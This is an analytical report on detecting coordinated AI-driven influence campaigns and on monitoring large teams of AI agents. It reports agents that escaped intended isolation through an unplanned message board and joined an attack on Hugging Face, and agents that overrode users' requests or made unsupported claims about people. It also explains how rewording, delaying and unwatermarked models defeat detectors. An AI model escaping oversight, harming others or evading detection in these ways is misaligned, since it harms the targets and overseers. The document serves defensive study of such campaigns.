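Coordination detectors examine groups of accounts instead of single ones. For each pair, they count how often both accounts do the same thing at nearly the same time, such as posting the same link, and compare that count with what chance would produce. They give more weight to matches on rare actions than on common ones. Groups with many unexpected matches are suspected of coordinating.

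The chance level needs careful calculation because it depends on when accounts post. A day has 720 two-minute periods, so two accounts that each post 20 times a day at random moments will post in the same period about eight times in two weeks. If both post only during the same eight hours, this will happen about 23 times without any coordination. Crude campaigns far exceed these numbers. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, some less than a second apart, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

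*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that detecting coordination from similar behavior assumes genuine users act somewhat distinctively. But viral trends and shared identities can make independent people act alike, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). Campaigns can also learn to make their accounts look less alike. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts now vary their posting intervals and copy the language of genuine communities.

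Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much such variation helps a campaign. They added artificial campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to real data from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign channel wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four posts pushing an invented story. The table gives the chance that a detector ranked a campaign channel as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

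| Signal | Campaign that makes no effort to hide it | Campaign that hides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords the post) |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | No better than guessing (no links) |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 (no distinctive names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day instead of four) |

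An operator with a language model can reword posts, delay them and leave out links with almost no effort, and these tactics defeat three of the five detectors. Comparing the meaning of posts works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English.

The detector scored 0.87 in the last row, on a campaign of ten channels that each wrote in their own style, but that performance is nearly useless in practice. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found 0.3 campaign channels on average, fewer than the 0.5 expected from ten channels drawn at random. To catch eight of the ten, the detector had to flag about 17% of the genuine channels, or roughly 32. The errors affected 29% of channels that gather news from elsewhere but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. The detector for similar wording had a different bias and flagged five of the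 eight Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war.

None of these detectors looked for accounts that repeatedly amplify one another. In Ballon's article, the researchers who simulated the campaign on X suggest that platforms look for them. The operators in their simulation mostly re-shared one another's posts, so this pattern may still be detectable when posts are reworded. But someone running such a campaign could tell the agents to stop if they knew platforms were checking for it.

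### When the background is also AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then moved the campaigns into their simulation, where the same model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The detector that compared meaning now scored only 0.57 to 0.61 and flagged more than half of the ordinary channels. The campaign channels were harder to find partly because they wrote more cover posts here, but mainly because the simulated ordinary channels were so similar to one another. By the detector's measure, they were about 40 times as similar as the real ones were.

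The researchers warn that coordinated campaigns may become harder to spot as people use language models to write more of their posts. Their simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since real users would choose different models and give them different instructions. Begin and colleagues found that giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. The ten copies were still worth only about two independent forecasters, so varied posts don't imply independent judgements.

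The simulation also shows how an experiment can settle whether something spread. Between 10 and 15 ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words when they could see its posts, and none did when they couldn't. Because the story was invented and the only planned difference was exposure, this is good evidence of influence. In two runs, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the story, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. An observer who relied on the detector would often mistake channels influenced by the campaign for part of it.

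### A good detector and a million accounts

Detectors with much better scores can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of a million accounts are artificial, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine accounts. It will flag 4,750 of the 5,000 artificial accounts and 19,900 of the 995,000 genuine ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts will belong to real people. For even half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.48% of genuine accounts.

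A second check can remove many false flags. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged accounts, about 4,510 artificial and 400 genuine ones would remain, so 92% of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a person who uses a scheduling tool to post and a language model to polish every sentence.

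The same arithmetic makes published scores hard to interpret. Ding, Han and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, report an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 is an average of the share of coordinated accounts a detector finds and the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose both shares were 87.3% in a test where half the accounts were coordinated. At the same error rates, only about 3% of flags would be correct on a platform where 0.5% of accounts are coordinated.

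Counting flags is also a poor way to estimate how many accounts are artificial. The detector in the main example would flag 2.5% of all accounts, five times the true share of artificial accounts, and it would still flag 2% if no accounts were artificial. An observer can correct for this only by knowing the false alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were really 2.4% rather than 2%, the same number of flags would mean that less than 0.1% of accounts were artificial.

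### Marks of origin and proof of personhood

Provenance marks are meant to record where content came from. One kind is a signed record, attached to a file, of the device or program that made the file. Another is a watermark in the text itself. The model that generates the text uses words from a secret list slightly more often than it otherwise would, and anyone with the list can check whether those words appear unusually often.

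Watermarks are hard to detect in short posts. Suppose the watermark's word list covers half of all word choices and the model picks from it 60% of the time. In a 1,000-word article, 600 words from the list would be six standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. In a 25-word post, the model would typically use 15, and about one in five human posts of that length would contain at least that many. Combining 40 posts from the same account solves this if one model wrote them all.

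A mark is useful evidence when it is present, but its absence proves little. Copying text into a new post removes a signed record, and rewording weakens a watermark. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also switch the watermark off, and the campaigns reported in September 2026 used such models. Marks would be more useful for identifying ordinary agents whose owners have no reason to hide them. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider disclosing which models their traders use, so that observers could give less weight to agreement between traders using the same model.

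Proof of personhood checks accounts instead of content. A trusted body verifies that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then issues a credential they can use without revealing their name. On Moltbook, counting each credential as one source would have cut the apparent number of sources by a factor of 88.

Such a credential limits how many voices one operator can have, so it directly addresses whether those voices are independent. It doesn't show who wrote a post, because a verified person can let an agent write it. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and the real people in a "cyborg" campaign would pass every check. The main drawback is for genuine users who can't or won't register.

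### Warnings before a tipping point

All these methods look for spread or coordination that has already begun. Early-warning signals, by contrast, are meant to show that a group is close to tipping. Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to settle after a small disturbance, which physicists call critical slowing down.

The effect appears in the earlier network, where everyone has four contacts and adopts after two of them have adopted. As a spread dies down, each round of adoptions is a fixed fraction of the one before. That fraction rises from about 32% when 5% of members are seeds to 75% at 10% and 93% at 11%, just below the tipping point of one ninth (about 11.1%). Small waves of adoption that last longer each month would be a reason to worry, even if none had grown large.

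These signals can fail. An observer needs a couple of hundred adoptions to distinguish 75% from 93% reliably, and has to know which round each occurred in. A long-running news story can also prolong a wave in a group that is nowhere near tipping. If an operator adds enough accounts to go from 5% to 12% overnight, there is no warning, because the group is never close to the tipping point for long enough for the signals to appear. The rare large cascades in Watts's dense networks would also come with little warning.

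The growth curve of a complex contagion could in principle be used to predict when it will take off. In the example with *C* = 10, the straight line puts take-off at the tenth step. Andres, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues found that a similar formula predicted the start of cascades fairly closely in their simulations, though it was somewhat early or late for some settings. But they knew the settings, and an observer would have to estimate them from the first few adopters.

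No one seems to have measured how often such warnings fail in networks that include AI agents. Even a fairly good alarm would be wrong most of the time if few communities were about to tip (the base-rate problem). For example, if 10 of 1,000 communities were about to tip, an alarm that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce eight correct warnings and 99 false ones. Such an alarm might be good enough for deciding where to look more closely, but not for removing anyone's account.

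## Monitoring a deployment of many agents

An operator can read every prompt, record what each agent sees, question the agents privately and change how they communicate. An outside observer can do none of this, so Premise 5 is much less likely to hold inside a deployment, as long as the operator starts keeping records before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a team of 30 agents is researching flood defences for a town council. Each agent reads the working notes of six colleagues, and all 30 can read and edit a shared file of facts. On Monday, Agent 1 looks up a pump in a manufacturer's table and writes down that it moves 600 litres of water a second. The table gives that figure for two pumps working together, so the correct number is 300.

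### Why testing one agent isn't enough

Suppose tests show that each agent misreads 1% of tables. If all 30 agents read one table each, there is a 26% chance that at least one misreads its table. The tests can't show how the other agents would respond to that error, because an agent tested alone never reads another agent's mistake.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of the company's Claude agents and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared giving each user their own agent with having one agent serve everyone. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four simulated settings, which included sharing a budget and placing a group food order. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled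 as teams grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people, which could start false beliefs.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that AI agents' choices tracked their peers' choices more closely than people's did. A single agent's decision to follow the majority could turn a group's gain from working together into a loss if the majority had the worse answer, or a loss into a gain if it had the better one.

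### Testing the team before it starts work

The operator can plant a false figure in the notes of one of an agent's colleagues, then two, and so on, and record how often the agent repeats it. This gives the agent's response curve, which the operator should measure with the number of contacts the agent will have in deployment. Baumann and Starnini used 200 queries for each point on a curve. At that rate, measuring an agent with six contacts takes 1,400 queries per claim, because the curve has seven points, from no contacts holding the claim to all six. Measuring a lead agent that reads the notes of all 29 others takes 6,000. With these curves, the operator can calculate how the claim would spread through different arrangements of the agents without querying the model again.

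The curves show which agents will accept a claim from a single source. They may not capture the effects of memory and argument, which were absent from Baumann and Starnini's experiment. A curve for one claim is also weak evidence of how agents will respond to another.

Running the whole team several times shows more of what will happen in use. Banerjee and Moghaddas did this with groups of 30 agents, the size of the flood team. Near the tipping point, the same forecast under the same conditions spread through some groups but not others. Suppose the operator plants the pump error in 40 copies of the flood team. In 33 copies, only one or two agents end up with the wrong figure, but in the other seven, about 24 do. The average is between five and six agents, although no run ends with a number close to that.

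An operator who does only a few runs can easily miss a rare failure. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight worlds for each kind of influence. With eight runs, an operator would have a 43% chance of never seeing a failure that happens in one run in ten. The operator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 299 runs if it happens in one run in a hundred.

Running a test 29 times may be too expensive for a large team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They produced about two billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write, so 29 runs would take about 58 billion. Operators will probably have to test smaller teams or shorter tasks, although agents with fewer contacts may respond differently. The tests also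 cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant.

### Records to keep while the team works

The Fermat project shows how a laboratory monitors a large team of agents. According to Martin, each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access, and could reach the team's shared code and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor later reviewed all of the team's actions.

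Controls like these are best suited to catching dangerous actions, and would probably miss an agent writing a wrong figure in its notes. The Fermat team was also protected because a computer checked every step of the proof and would have rejected a false one. Most research has no such check, so the operator needs other records to find out what agents have come to believe.

By Wednesday, 14 of the flood team's agents are using the wrong figure. The exposure record lists who read each note, when they read it and where its content came from. Two of the six colleagues who read Agent 1's notes copied the figure. One of them, Agent 9, added it to the shared file, and eight more agents copied it from there. The remaining three agents had seen neither the notes nor the file entry. They run on the same model as Agent 1 and had misread the same table in the same way.

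If the operator had watched only Agent 1, they would have seen two of these ten copies. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* recommends monitoring relays for this reason. The paper inferred this recommendation from the associations it measured and did not test whether watching relays catches more errors.

An exposure record shows that an agent read something, but not whether it influenced the agent. The operator also loses track of a claim when an agent rewords it without citing its source, so the operator should require every entry in the shared file to name its source. A more serious gap is that the record omits channels the operator doesn't know about. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unplanned message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's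 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The record takes little storage for a small team. If each of the 30 agents reads six colleagues' notes once an hour, the record grows by 180 entries an hour. If 1,000 agents all read one another's notes, each round adds almost a million entries. In a network that includes both people and agents, the record also reveals what people read, which reduces their privacy.

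An action log records what agents write and what they do, such as which items they approve, rank highly or pass on. The software that carries out these actions can log them with little effort, though reviewing the log takes more work. Agents' stated plans are a poor substitute for this log. In *Belief Cascades*, only 72.7% of the persuasive techniques that persuaders planned to use appeared in the messages they wrote. Reasoning logs can also mislead. Hashemi and colleagues found that every log they examined from one model, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the songs' popularity. This confirms that the model noticed the popularity counts, but it doesn't show how much they affected its choices.

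Belief probes can detect a change that an agent never mentions. Every hour, the operator could ask a temporary copy of each agent how many pumps the town needs. Using a copy keeps the question out of the agent's own memory, where it might affect later work. *Belief Cascades* also put its questions to each model without a persona, messages or a network, to find the model's default answer. Operators should do the same, because an agent that drifts towards its model's default may not have learned anything from its peers.

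Probes cover only the questions the operator thinks to ask, so they are better suited to checking a few important conclusions than every fact in the notes. Asking 30 agents 20 questions each per hour adds 600 model calls an hour, and each call processes everything the agent currently has in view.

### Removing a false belief

The operator corrects Agent 1's notes and the shared file on Wednesday afternoon. This removes the source, but the belief may persist, as it did in Banerjee and Moghaddas's groups after the last committed agent had gone. So the operator asks each agent how much water one pump moves. Suppose ten of the 14 still answer 600 because they had copied the figure into their own notes.

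The operator now has to clean up every document that contains the error, then reset the agents that still have it in memory. Resetting the agents first could fail, because they will read the documents again. Some documents may contain the error without mentioning the figure. For example, if the town needs to move 2,400 litres a second, an agent that relies on the wrong figure will recommend four pumps instead of eight. Searching for "600" won't find that recommendation, but the exposure and action records together show what each agent wrote after reading the figure.

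Resetting a few agents at a time may also fail. In the earlier example of lock-in, agents adopted a claim at 70% support and dropped it only below 30%. Suppose everyone in a large group believes the claim and can see everyone else. If the operator resets 20% of the agents, the reset agents see that 80% still believe the claim and adopt it again. If the operator resets 40%, those agents stay undecided, but the other 60% keep believing it. The rest give up the claim only if the operator resets more than 70% at once.

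This advice about resets is an inference from the thresholds. Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment couldn't test it because their agents had no memories of their own. Resets also destroy good work, and restoring Monday morning's memories would erase nearly three days of an agent's notes. That is a reason to reset only the agents that still give the wrong answer, and to reset them all at once.

### Arranging the team so that errors spread less

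Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment is the most direct test of hiding popularity counts. Showing the counts but listing the songs in random order helped partly. Sorting the list by popularity instead moved choices further from the independent ones for 12 of the 13 models and increased the average divergence by 65%. Making the models' output less random did not help. The flood team's shared file should therefore not show how many agents have used a figure. When counts are useful, hiding them would make agents' choices worse, but the experiment couldn't measure this effect because there was no right song to recommend.

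Agents on different models share fewer errors than agents on the same model, though perhaps still too many. At the error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, 30 agents on one model would provide as much information as 1.4 independent agents, and 30 agents on different models only as much as 2.4. Mixing models could also lead agents to ignore good advice from those on other models, if they favour colleagues that run on their own model as Soffer and colleagues' models favoured peers of their own colour. We can't tell from Hashemi and colleagues' single-model groups whether mixing models prevents cascades.

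An operator can also limit whose notes each agent reads. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' team of programmers, few ideologies spread when the first agent could message only one colleague. But each contact can be more persuasive to an agent that has few of them, as in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, so the operator should test the whole team again after changing its links. Suppose the pump error now takes over one of 40 copies instead of seven of 40. If the change had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

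Agents with separate tasks may lose little by being kept apart. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments, describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but they also wrote about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, both groups needed about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, which implies that the communicating agents missed nine that the separate agents found.

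Agents need to share more information when their tasks depend on one another. Martin reports that Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state. In Paliskara and colleagues' group food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. An agent can't work out what somebody else wants to eat by thinking on its own. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, but which fixes worked depended on the setting.

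### Resistance to peers also blocks corrections

An operator who instructs agents to distrust their peers may also make them reject good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off for 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. Each model answered questions alone, then again after learning that several peers all disagreed with it. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

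With no special instruction, the models' resistance was 74.9% and their receptivity 59.6% on general-knowledge questions. On obscure facts, resistance was 17.8% and receptivity 94.3%. The table shows how four instructions changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Instruction to the model | General knowledge: resistance | General knowledge: receptivity | Obscure facts: resistance | Obscure facts: receptivity |
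| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflect on the answer | +7.9 | −15.3 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Take on an "empowered" persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Decide on the merits, and change only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Among the instructions that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, every one that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model can't tell whether a confident peer is right or wrong. An instruction can make the model rely more on its own answer, but it doesn't help the model identify which peers are right.

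For general knowledge, asking the model to reflect improves accuracy only if the model is right when its peers are wrong at least 1.9 times as often as it is wrong when they are right. Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently. An agent is then at least 729 times as likely to be the only one wrong as the only one right, so the instruction would lower accuracy. It makes sense only when agents share errors, because they run on the same model or copied the same source.

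The flood team had both problems. The operator could use the exposure record to tell the agents that ten colleagues had all taken their figure from Agent 1, instead of making the agents permanently sceptical. This would give the agents new information, which Hussain and Nielbo argue is necessary to improve both resistance and receptivity. Nobody has tested this use of the record.

Reasoning provided such information when models could work out the answer for themselves. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, though the second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 19.2). In subjects that rely on recall, it made little difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo therefore advise operators to have agents work out an answer before they see their peers' answers, where possible. The experiment did not test this order,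 since its models saw their peers' answers first and then reasoned.

A peer that gives the right answer can also help a model keep its own. When peers all gave the same wrong answer, models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on general knowledge questions, but this fell to 15.3% when one peer was right. A peer that gave a different wrong answer made no clear difference, so appointing an agent to disagree with the rest is not enough.

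Agents can't work out a pump's capacity by reasoning, but they can look it up. Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking things up would improve both resistance and receptivity, but they have not tested this. The operator could require a second agent to check a figure against the manufacturer's table before it enters the shared file. Since four agents on the same model misread that table, the second agent should run on a different model.
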